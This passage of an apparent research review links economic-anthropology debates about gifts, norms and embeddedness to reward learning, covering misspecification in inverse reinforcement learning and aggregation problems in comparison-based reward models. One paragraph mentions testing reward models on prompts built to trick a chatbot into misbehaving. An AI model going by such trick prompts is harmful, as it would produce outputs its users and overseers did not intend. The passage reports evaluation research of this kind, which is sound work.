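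The ratings in this example are invented, but the method is testable because the ratings don't come from the dictators' choices. Krupka and Weber found that the weights on money and appropriateness were fairly constant across experiments, so they could use those weights to predict how changing the game would affect behaviour. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019), in *Rhetoric matters*, also found that different descriptions of dictator games evoke different norms, which influence choices.

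If the designer picks the frame after seeing what people do, adding it only relabels the failure. A designer could explain Haifa by assuming that the frame changes from "favour" to "purchase" when the fine begins and never changes back. The same assumption would have wrongly predicted more lateness in Asnières. The designer could add an exception for fines that parents helped to design, but the only evidence for it would be the case it was added to explain.

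Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, point out that players who get no label may supply their own, as the Orma did when they recognized the harambee. If a learner records only the rules and the payments, its data will not include what the game reminded players of.

If designers put the whole list of options into the state, no choice from one list can contradict a choice from another. The model in Ridout (2020), *A Model of Justification*, is easier to test, because choices among as few as three options can prove it wrong. Suppose a person would rather watch film 1 alone than film 2 alone, and either one alone than film 1 beside a disabled stranger. When film 1 is showing in both rooms, this person sits with the stranger, because avoiding them would look bad. When film 2 is showing in the empty room, the person goes there, since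 a taste in films is an acceptable excuse. The person also picks film 1 over film 2 when both would be watched alone. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options fits them. Ridout explains them with one fixed preference and a set of preferences that the person thinks a decent person could have. The person chooses only what some preference in that set would justify.

In Haifa, though, the parents' reward function may not have changed. The fine may have changed only their beliefs about the consequences of being late, by teaching them that the centre would do nothing worse than charge them. A centre could test this by promising never to exclude a child for late pickups, without introducing a fine. If lateness rose, the learner should keep its reward function and correct its model of what parents expect to happen.

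## How have the two positions been reconciled?

The fine in Haifa may have changed what the late parents wanted, what they expected to happen, or their relationship with the teachers. Scholars who have tried to reconcile formalists and substantivists since the 1980s have disagreed over much the same set of explanations. Depending on which scholar they followed, an engineer would change a different part of a reward learner: the features it records, its prior over reward functions (the probability it assigns to each one before seeing any choices), the rule linking rewards to choices, or the unit it models, which could be a relationship instead of a person.

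### Social ties inside markets

In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, Granovetter (1985) thought that economic behaviour in non-market societies was less embedded in social relations than Polanyi's followers claimed, and that in modern markets it was more embedded than economists allowed. He chose not to discuss non-market societies, so he offered no evidence for the first claim, but his case for the second is much better.

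Even buying petrol takes some trust, since a driver who hands over a $20 bill for $5 worth of petrol is counting on the attendant for change. In the Moroccan bazaar, which looks like a typical example of haggling, people rely on what they know of one another from past dealings. Diamond traders seal valuable deals with a handshake because they belong to a close-knit community in which news of cheating spreads quickly.

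Granovetter argued that this kind of trust is a property of relationships rather than individuals. In a burning theatre, strangers may stampede because nobody can be sure that the others will walk out calmly, but families in burning houses do not trample one another. Both reactions can come from the same reward function. Suppose walking is worth 10 if the others walk and 0 if they run, and running is worth 6 either way. Walking is then better only if the others are more than 60% likely to walk, which a person might believe of a family but not of a crowd. A learner that was trained only on theatre fires, and did not account for what people expected of one another, would infer that people prefer running.

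In Granovetter's view, adding social norms to the utility function does not solve the problem. Economists had usually pictured people who pursue only self-interest, while those who wanted to include society tended to picture people who follow rules learned long ago. Both kinds of people decide alone, because their current relationships hardly matter. Models with roles such as "husband" and "wife" similarly leave out each couple's history and their ties to other people. A reward learner would therefore need to record two people's history with each other and who else knows them both. It also could not assume that a close tie always makes people honest, because trust creates opportunities to cheat, as when an embezzler wins enough trust to get access to the accounts.

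Granovetter still kept rational action as "a good working hypothesis". Managers who evade audits look irrational to an observer who assumes they want to maximize the firm's profit, but their behaviour makes sense once he knows their ambitions and alliances. Granovetter thought economics erred more by neglecting social structure than by its naive psychology. For a reward learner, this means adding features and modelling people's expectations of one another before changing the Boltzmann rule. As with frames, the designer has to record the social ties before seeing the behaviour they are meant to explain.

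Granovetter (2000) went further in *A Theoretical Agenda for Economic Sociology* and argued that norms and identities shape what people take their interests to be. If so, a new relationship could change the reward function as well as the expectations.

### Two kinds of value in every economy

In *Trade's Reason*, Gudeman (2006) argues that each position describes part of every economy. People share a "base", such as a lineage's land or a household's food, in one domain and trade competitively with anyone in the other. Neither domain is an earlier stage of history. Competitive trade forces people to compare costs and gains, but within a community they also care about kinship, merit and standing, which can't be measured on a common scale.

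Gudeman, an anthropologist, also disagrees with economists about where a common measure comes from. They assume that people rank their options and then go to market, while he thinks that trading itself creates the measure. Farmers in rural Panama measured the space for a house with their arms, harvests with gourds and baskets, and the day's food with plates and pots. Gudeman wanted to combine their land, labour and revenues into one figure, such as a rate of profit, but the farmers had no interest in it, according to a passage of his that Bhandari (2007) reproduced in *commensuration*.

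If Gudeman is right, a learner should keep separate scores for land, food and social standing until trade gives people a rate for exchanging one for another, much as in the three-stage model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. He also argues that the habit of calculating spreads from trade into family and community life, so an engineer should expect the choice rule to change over time.

The Panamanian measures are weak support for this, because a farmer may have no use for a profit rate and still know how many baskets of maize a day's help is worth. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that asks people to choose repeatedly, at varying rates, between familiar goods they have never exchanged for one another, and checks the choices against GARP. If trading creates the scale, people's early choices should often contradict one another and their later ones less often, whereas if the scale comes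 first, their choices should be consistent from the start.

In *Anthropology and Economy*, Gudeman describes car salespeople who befriended him and disappeared once he had signed the contract. One had invited him to Las Vegas. He expects some economists to reply that buyer and seller were both maximizing preferences for money and friendship. He dismisses such explanations as "just-so stories" and thinks the dealers used friendliness to make money.

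But the two explanations make different predictions, so the economists' version can be tested. Dealers who valued the friendship for itself would call again after the sale, but dealers who wanted only money would not. A reward function that counts only money already fits the second kind of dealer. The example shows that people mix sociability with trade, but it isn't evidence against utility maximization. It also shows the risk of learning from limited data, since a learner that had watched only the negotiations could easily conclude that dealers enjoy their customers' company even if they want only money.

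### Mixed motives and learned preferences

In his textbook *Economies and Cultures*, later revised with Lisa Cliggett, Wilk (1996) connects the dispute to three rival views of human nature: people are self-interested, they are social and act as members of groups, or they are moral and follow their culture's ideas of right and wrong. Wilk and Cliggett treat all three motives as real and leave it to research to determine which one is at work in a given case.

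A reward learner could follow this advice by starting with a prior that covers all three motives. In an invented example, a villager helps various people mend their roofs, and the learner begins by giving each motive a probability of one third. The table shows how likely each act would be under each motive.

| What the villager does | Self-interest | Loyalty to the village | A moral rule to help anyone |
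|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a neighbour who can return the favour | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Helps a neighbour who is about to move away | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Helps a passing stranger | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The first act leaves the three probabilities unchanged, however often the learner sees it. The second changes them to 6%, 38% and 56%, and the third then changes them to 1%, 7% and 92%. So the learner can identify the motive only from situations where the motives lead to different acts. The calculation also assumes that one motive explains everything the villager does. If the motive varies with the situation, the learner has to infer it separately for each kind of situation.

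The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who worked with Henrich and colleagues on the 15-society study, kept maximization but dropped the assumption of selfishness. They argued that culture and institutions shape what people prefer and believe. *Altruism and morality* reports that Gintis called this the "beliefs, preferences, and constraints" model to avoid the misleading connotations of the word "rational". In Haifa, for instance, the fine changed a constraint and may also have changed parents' beliefs about exclusion or their preference for being punctual.

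The natural change is to give a reward learner different priors for people who grew up under different institutions, which it would then update for each individual. This helps more when members of the same society are more alike. In the ultimatum games, a proposer's society accounted for about 12% of the variation in offers, so knowing the society would reduce the typical error in predicting an offer by only about 6% (√0.88 ≈ 0.94).

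Granovetter had made a related objection to an earlier book by Bowles and Gintis, which argued that American schools train future workers to follow rules. He complained that on such an account, anyone who knows a person's class can predict the rest of that person's behavior, and the person's current relationships make no difference. A learner with a separate prior for each society would have the same weakness unless it also recorded people's current relationships.

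*Altruism and morality* objects that even a generous utility function leaves out moral motives. By the essay's definition, an altruist may accept a net loss of utility to help someone, which a utility maximizer never does. This objection depends on treating utility as satisfaction. Gintis and a co-author instead treated utility as a description of choices, which "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". On that view, a utility function only ranks outcomes, so it can rank a stranger's rescue above the rescuer's own safety.

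The essay's point about motives is stronger when circumstances change. The essay argues that most people would refrain from murder even in a country that did not punish it. A learner that had attributed their restraint to fear of prison would predict many more murders there.

### When is concern for other people a mistake?

In *How everyday ethics becomes a moral economy, and vice versa*, Keane (2019) criticizes behavioural economists, who study how people depart from the standard model, for often treating the influence of other people as a source of bias. Keane, an anthropologist, argues that this influence is part of what reasoning is for. The article discusses organ donation and sex work, which involve both market calculation and relationships that people value for their own sake and resist treating as a means to an end. In a published comment, Susana Narotzky agrees that behavioural economists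 take other people into account only as outside sources of irrational behaviour.

This matters for the choice rule, which determines what a learner counts as a mistake. Suppose someone regularly pays 10 euros extra to buy from a cousin's shop. A learner with a model of family bias would discount the cousin's influence and recommend a cheaper shop. Keane's argument implies that this recommendation is the mistake and that the reward function should account for the cousin.

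A designer cannot tell from the purchases alone which view is right, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The designer also should not assume that people value every social influence on them. The shopper may feel bullied by the cousin and welcome an excuse to stop. The designer could ask the shopper, but people do not always answer frankly about their relatives.

### Is the dispute over?

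In *One Hundred Years of Substantivist Economic Anthropology*, Hann (2021) thinks the substantivists largely won. He cannot name anyone in recent decades who would fully accept either label, but he calls much current work "substantively substantivist" because it studies institutions and values closely through fieldwork. On his account, economic anthropologists seldom cite Polanyi because they take his teachings for granted. *Cash on the Table* (2017) supports Hann's view, presenting the claim that economic behaviour is embedded in every society as one of the few laws anthropologists have produced.

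Hann's standard for who counts as a substantivist is so broad that the substantivists win easily. He includes a Marxist and a follower of Max Weber because their fieldwork is good. He also includes Malinowski, though he points out that Malinowski's typical Trobriand islander was an individual scheming to maximize his satisfaction. The winner was therefore a way of gathering evidence, which is compatible with utility functions. Hann rejects the strong form of substantivism, which treats the economy as merely part of kinship and religion, and he sees room for work with economists.

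One of Hann's examples shows why a reward learner would need evidence of this quality. After socialism ended in Romania, many people in the Transylvanian village of Vlaicu were keen to keep farming in associations under their former managers. The anthropologist Katherine Verdery, who drew on an economist's model of socialism, concluded that they had no real choice and that the old elites were manipulating them. Hann has doubts, partly because villagers also told her they had good memories of the socialist years. Verdery explains their behaviour by their options, but their preferences could also explain it. Readers can weigh the two explanations only because she reported evidence that did not suit her theory, and a dataset that recorded only who joined an association would lack that evidence.

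Elardo (2012), in *Economic Anthropology After the Great Debate*, says the dispute "passed unresolved" by the end of the 1960s. Anthropologists interested in institutions could then continue the substantivist tradition, which Elardo links to an older school of institutional economics, or join the "new" institutional economists, who explain customs and organizations as efficient solutions to economic problems. Elardo thinks the dispute can be resolved only if these anthropologists move beyond the new school.

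A designer who saw the barber's share in Gonda as efficient insurance would expect villagers to stop paying it once they had cheaper insurance. One who thought villagers paid it because custom required it would expect them to continue.

### Do the settlements agree?

The proposals all accept that people in every society calculate and that relationships matter even in markets. They differ on whether a single utility function can explain a person's behavior.

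| Proposal | Main change to a reward learner | Can one utility function explain a person's choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Granovetter, in 1985 | Features and the unit modelled | Largely, if the analyst knows the person's ties and includes goals such as approval and status |
| Bowles and Gintis | Prior over rewards | It can describe them, but culture and institutions explain its contents |
| Wilk and Cliggett | Prior over several kinds of motive | Research has to decide case by case |
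| Gudeman | Separate scores and a choice rule that changes | Only where trade has created a common measure |
| Keane | What the choice rule counts as a mistake | No, because neither individual psychology nor collective norms are enough |

Gudeman and the two economists disagree about facts, and an experiment on untraded goods could help settle the matter. Keane and the economists disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. A utility function that gives weight to a relationship might predict a kidney donor's decision without explaining why the relationship matters. That could be enough for a learner that only has to predict, but one meant to help the donor also has to learn which influences the donor would want it to respect.

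These proposals also make it hard to sort whole societies into market and non-market ones. Granovetter (2005) defines embeddedness as the extent to which economic action depends on non-economic factors, and this extent varies within a society. Americans buy both petrol and diamonds for money, but diamond traders care a great deal about whom they deal with. Tiv women haggled over yams at the market, while the heads of their families arranged marriages by quite different rules.

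A learner that records only which society a person belongs to has to average over such settings. Suppose people in two towns agree to 80% of requests from kin and 20% of requests from strangers, but kin make 10% of the requests in one town and 70% in the other. A learner that records only the town will predict 26% agreement for every request in the first town and 62% in the second, which is wrong for both kin and strangers. A learner that records only whether the requester is kin will predict the correct rates in both towns.

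Real communities differ from each other more than these two towns do. In the Greenland villages, a learner would also need to know each person's livelihood, which a label for the type of society would not include.

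## How far off is the learned reward when the model of the person is wrong?

A designer who records kinship, debts and livelihoods will still leave something out, because nobody has a complete model of how people choose. How much this matters depends on how large an error it causes in the reward function the learner infers. Researchers have studied the size of this error in inverse reinforcement learning, mostly with proofs and simulations. Their results range from no error to an almost unlimited one, depending on what the learner gets wrong.

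### A gift returned out of duty

In an invented example, a neighbour gave a woman a basket of fish last year, and custom requires her to give one back. She loses 2 utils by giving up a basket, but she is mildly fond of the neighbour and gains 1 util from the neighbour having it. If she owed nothing, giving would leave her 1 util worse off. But if she fails to repay, she loses 3 utils to shame. Returning the basket therefore leaves her at −1 and keeping it leaves her at −3, a gap of 2. With β at 1, she repays such gifts 88% of the time.

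The learner knows what a basket costs her but has no record of debts. It assumes that

log-odds of giving = liking − 2

It observes log-odds of 2, so it infers a liking of 4, which is twice the cost of a basket. Her real liking is 1, which is less than the cost.

The model fits perfectly, and watching her repay more gifts only makes the learner more certain of the wrong number. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for people whose behaviour fits a nearby but wrong reward function. The learner converges on the wrong function, and "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of choice is wrong, the reward it implies need not be the person's own. Data on which gifts she owed would help, because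 the learner could then work out the correct liking of 1 from the others, which she makes only 27% of the time.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes a similar problem in models of how people interpret one another. If Alice and Bob share several dishes, a standard model attributes this to their tastes, inferring that each wanted to eat several. Earlier models often reduced a relationship to how much one person values what happens to the other, as the learner's liking term does. The 2026 study makes the relationship a separate part of the model.

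### Errors that leave the best choice intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the person are harmless. In their framework, a person with the true reward function R* acts according to some process g. The learner assumes a different process f and settles on a reward function R′ that would have produced the same behaviour under f:

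f(R′) = g(R*)

The learner has unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from its model of the person or from ambiguity in the data. The model is robust to the mistake if the learned reward R′ is always equivalent to the true reward R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

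The Boltzmann model is robust to many errors by the weaker standard. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the ferry is the best of a commuter's several options, the commuter can take it on 51% of mornings or on 99%, and can split the other mornings among the worse options in any proportion. The learner will estimate incorrectly how much worse those options are, but it will still identify the ferry as the best. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which affects only the scale of the utilities.

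A model that assumes perfect choice treats every action a person takes as one of the best available. If a commuter who usually takes the ferry takes the bus once by mistake, the learned reward must rate the two equally.

Whether the Boltzmann model is robust to the woman's sense of duty depends on what counts as her reward. If duty is a pressure on her rather than something she wants, her best action is to keep the basket, but she returns it 88% of the time, so the model fails even the weaker standard. If she wants to honour her debts, returning the basket is her best action, and the learner gets this one choice right. But it still attributes the choice to liking, and will predict that she gives just as readily when she owes nothing.

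### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a traveller can go straight home or stop at a friend's house on the way. Now add 90 to the reward for arriving at the friend's house and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel:

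90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 therefore cannot tell the altered reward function from the original. But if the traveller's discount factor is really 0.95, the changes add up to 90 − 95 = −5. With changes a thousand times larger, the total would be −5,000, which could outweigh everything else the traveller cares about.

The standard models are equally sensitive to errors about how actions lead to outcomes. On a slippery floor, for example, a step to the right might be equally likely to end directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for ending directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonals. Both average 1 for the step, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes where the walker intends, the step gets 1 under the first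 function and −1 under the second. A learner that is wrong about the floor can therefore infer the opposite of what the walker wants. It would have a similar problem in Haifa if it misjudged what parents expected to happen when they came late.

Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward function. They had presumed in their first paper that it would, but left this for later work. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees that the learned function will be closer than 0.5 to the true one.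 The same is true of any error about how actions lead to outcomes.

These are worst-case results, because a single pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. A learner biased toward small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to add 90,000 in one place and subtract 100,000 in another. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the learner to certain reward functions may avoid the problem, if the true one is among them.

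Still, real learners almost certainly get discounting wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume people discount at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. This could matter a good deal for gifts, since a Kula trader may wait a year for a return gift.

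### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. They measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's choice probabilities exactly and grows as its predictions get less accurate. They prove that even when this divergence is tiny, the squared error in the learned reward can be more than half its maximum possible value.

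Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person's true reward favours low numbers, but the person greatly overrates a tiny range around 1. If the learner observes a single choice of 1, it infers a preference for high numbers. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's mistake has to affect exactly the choices the learner observes. The woman's case needs no such coincidence. If the learner observes only gifts she owes, the debt has altered every choice in its data. Her behaviour also differs greatly from the learner's model of her, so the error in the learned reward is less surprising.

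Hong and colleagues then prove that the error stays under control if two conditions hold. First, the data must single out one reward function. Second, the choice probabilities must be what mathematicians call strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. The second condition can fail even in a simple problem. In one of their three-by-three grids, going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Where both conditions hold,

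expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The constant c is larger when the fit worsens more sharply as the reward moves away from its best value.

The woman's case meets both conditions if her liking must lie between 0 and 4. Given her true liking, the learner's model predicts that she will return 27% of gifts, but she returns 88%, a divergence of about 0.83. The constant c is at most 0.105, and even at that value the bound allows a squared error of about 16, or an error of about 4. The actual error is 3, so the bound holds, but it isn't useful here because two values between 0 and 4 can't differ by more than 4 anyway. The bound is informative only when the model of the person is already fairly good.

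Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved. They also recorded ten real people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The closer the learner's model was to the players' actual behaviour, the better it located the pad they were aiming for. This result is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, so it could not contain hidden additions that cancel each other out.

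That is also the main reason the two teams reach different conclusions. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit the data equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between two reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for giving differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite actions. The optimistic result is a fair guide when a designer has reduced the reward to a few numbers that the data can determine. With a free-form reward function, a better model of the person does not guarantee a better reward.

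### Known and unknown biases

Some errors in the model matter more than others, and *Human irrationality* compares several of them. In its simulations of drivers merging into traffic, as in the detour around the hole, short-sighted people revealed more about their reward than far-sighted ones. The drivers planned three, five or seven steps ahead. There were four possible reward functions, so a learner with no data would give the true one a probability of 25%. When the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned, this probability rose to a geometric average of about 50% after watching a three-step driver and about 44% after watching a five-step driver. It stayed at 25% after watching a seven-step driver, because such drivers merged between the same two cars whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

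A learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann choice can end up worse off than one that ignores the person's behaviour. Suppose a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth 1, and the learner starts by giving equal probability to these values and to the reverse. A short-sighted person walks to the nearby reward. With β at 1, and ignoring the effort of walking, the Boltzmann rule gives this choice a probability of 5% under the true values and 95% under the reversed ones. The learner's probability for the true values drops from 50% to 5%, and after a second trip to 0.2%. In the study's own simulations, assuming Boltzmann choice did far more damage than the biases did when the learner knew about them.

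The learner could avoid most of this error even with an imperfect model. In many of the simulations, it did much better than with the Boltzmann rule when it assumed the right kind of bias in the person, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting but the person was actually planning only a few steps ahead.

### Learning the biases from data

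If nobody knows which biases people have, a learner might infer them along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tested this with 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people on random 14-by-14 grids. In the version shown here, the learner knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and used them to train a neural network to plan as the person did. It then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a program earned by acting on the inferred rewards.

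| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect choice | Learner assumes Boltzmann choice | Learner infers how the person plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| Boltzmann | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Boltzmann and short-sighted | 78% | 91% | 96% |
| Boltzmann and easily tempted | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% |

The 9% shows how badly a learner can do when it assumes perfect choice and the person makes random errors, as Skalse and Abate's proof would suggest. Assuming Boltzmann choice for a short-sighted person did much less harm here than in *Human irrationality*. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. A program can earn most of the reward on a grid by finding one of the best squares, whereas *Human irrationality* penalized the learner for being confident and wrong.

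Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the person was perfect, an exact calculation that assumed rational choice earned 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the learned planner. With short-sighted people who made no random errors, the exact calculation earned 88%, compared with 81% for the learned planner.

The learner also needed a good starting point. When it had no known rewards and did not begin with a planner trained to be rational, it earned only 3% of the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest. Yet this version best predicted what people would do on new grids with the walls moved. It predicted 72% of the perfect person's moves, while the exact calculation that had earned 98% of the reward predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. So a learner can predict behaviour well in a new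 setting without having learned a useful reward.

The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The study says people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and the ethnography gives a reason to agree. The woman may compare prices carefully in a shop and follow custom with her neighbour, so a planner learned from her shopping would not reveal her sense of duty.

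These experiments used grids, small random decision problems, simulated driving and a landing game, none of which involved gifts or debts. Applying the results to reciprocity is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because obligation, like short-sightedness, pushes choices consistently in one direction. But the strength of an obligation changes with each gift, and nobody in these experiments had a bias that depended on what another person did.

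Recent work has not filled this gap. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, tests what happens when people are much noisier than the learner assumes, for example when the true β is 0.01 but the learner uses 5. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models human feedback with the Boltzmann rule.

### Acting on the wrong reward

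The mistake does no harm as long as the learner only predicts whether the woman will repay a gift, since its prediction of 88% is correct. It does harm when a robot uses the inferred reward to act for her. Suppose she lets the robot manage her store of fish when she owes the neighbour one basket. Under the inferred reward, every basket given away is worth 4 utils and costs 2, so the robot gives away as many as it can. In reality, the first basket settles the debt, and each one after that leaves her 1 util worse off.

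| Baskets the robot can give | Gain the robot expects | Her actual gain over giving nothing | Loss compared with giving one basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | −7 | 9 |
| 50 | 100 | −47 | 49 |

The error in the inferred liking is 3 in every row. The harm grows because the robot can act on that error at a larger scale, and its estimate of how well off she is rises as her situation gets worse. With a single basket, the robot looks perfectly aligned with her wishes, so a test at that scale would not reveal the problem.

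Skalse and Abate's measure of distance has a guarantee of the same form. The loss from acting on the wrong reward function is at most a constant times that function's distance from the true one, times the gap between the best and worst results the robot could bring about. A larger store widens that gap. Hong and colleagues did not try to bound this kind of loss, because some environments amplify even small errors in the reward.

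An engineer could add a term for the debt and guess its size. If the guess is 2.5 instead of the true 3, the learner infers a liking of 1.5. That is still too high, but it is less than the cost of a basket, so the robot gives one and stops. If the guess is 1.9, the inferred liking is 2.1, which is more than the cost, and the robot empties the store. Raising the guess from 0 to 1.9 therefore removes almost two-thirds of the error in the reward without helping the woman, but a further increase to 2.1 solves her problem because the robot then stops after one basket.

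## Do reward models trained on comparisons share the problem?

The robot that empties the woman's store of fish learned from watching her. Developers of language models mostly rely on people who read two texts and pick one, which doesn't involve giving anything to anyone. Learning from these comparisons avoids some of the difficulties of gift exchange but creates others.

### Rating text as a setting

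A typical rater is a paid contractor who compares pairs of answers to strangers' questions. This job meets most of the definition of a market-like setting. The rater never meets the person who asked, would treat any other stranger's question the same way, and has no further obligation to anyone afterwards. The answers have no prices, but the rater has to trade off their qualities to reach an overall judgment.

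The developer supplies both answers, so the options the rater chose between are known. But the choice doesn't affect the rater. The woman who owed a basket of fish would feel shame if she kept it, while a rater who reads about her feels none and loses nothing by preferring an answer that tells her to keep it. A reward model therefore learns what outsiders think of advice about debts, which may differ from what people in debt would choose. The neighbours' gossip doesn't affect outsiders, but they may not know the custom.

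Raters often have to choose between two answers even if they would rather not. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing answers from two unnamed models, can decline to choose. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 17.0% of the votes it studied were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. A tie could mean that the answers were equally good or that the voter couldn't compare them. If a developer forces a choice in such cases, the votes will probably split about evenly, and the two answers will get nearly the same score under the Bradley–Terry rule.

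An even split among raters can also hide a large difference in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. Suppose that in one village, returning a gift at once is an insult. Raters who don't know this will see little difference between two polite replies, even if one of them would give that insult and end a friendship. The reward model will then learn similar rewards for both replies.

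### What pooling raters hides

Most reward models receive the question and the answers, but not the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled ratings teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need it. The Arena data have the same gap, since they record the date, language and type of task but not who voted (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

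Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score fitted to such data ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, voters rank all the candidates, and each candidate gets a point from a voter for every rival that voter ranked lower. For a reward model, this means ranking each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common. At the best fit, the scores must predict as many wins for each answer as it actually gets, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

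The utilities in the next example come from one of their proofs, but the story is invented. A user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a cousin, and raters compare three answers.

| Raters | Lend it all | Lend half, with a repayment date | Say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, who think kin have a duty to help | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30%, who want clear terms | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10%, who think family loans end badly | 0 | 1 | 2 |
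| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Lending it all has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other answers. But the reward model ranks lending half first, because that answer wins 90% of its comparisons with the refusal. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for lending it all, 1.17 for lending half and 0 for the refusal. These scores imply that 46% of raters prefer lending it all to lending half, when 60% do. If the developer had left out the refusal, lending it all would have come first. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included.

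Raters who understood this could vote strategically. If more than a sixth of the first group pretended to prefer saying no over lending half, their favourite would move into first place.

Every rater in the example has a consistent utility function, so the error comes entirely from fitting one function to all of them. A village learner makes the same mistake if it averages over kin and strangers. The answer with the highest average utility may not be the right one, since averaging assumes that one person's 10 is comparable with another's 3. Comparisons also can't reveal the average. If half the raters gain 3 from an answer and the other half lose 1, the average is +1. If the first half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, the average is −1, but the vote splits evenly in both cases.

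Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers in the same order as average utility if, roughly speaking, the context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. A duty to kin doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the value of only some answers.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that a developer cannot identify the groups from pairwise choices alone. For example, suppose half the raters prefer lending it all to lending half, and lending half to saying no, while the other half have the reverse order. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if all the raters chose at random. Asking each rater to rank all three answers would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the two groups would put lending half first, but some raters choosing at random would.

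Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of utilities for each answer instead of one score. They trained reward models on comparisons in which raters had judged either how helpful or how harmful the answers were, then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A standard model trained on both kinds of judgment ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on judgments of harm. One version of the new method did so 32% of the time, but this fell to 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the predicted range, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same.

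That form of caution suits dangerous requests better than family loans. If the method recovered the utilities in the table exactly, ranking by the low end would put saying no first, because its worst value, 2, is the highest of any option. But 90% of the raters prefer lending half.

### Do the comparisons form cycles?

Pooled votes can form a cycle even if no individual's choices do. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No utility function fits these majority preferences, although one fits each rater's ranking. A reward model trained on the pooled votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair.

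*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no answer beats every other by a majority, the majority preferences must form a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes one alternative, which is to train the chatbot to vary its answers so that no rival is preferred to it on average. In this example, it would give each answer a third of the time.

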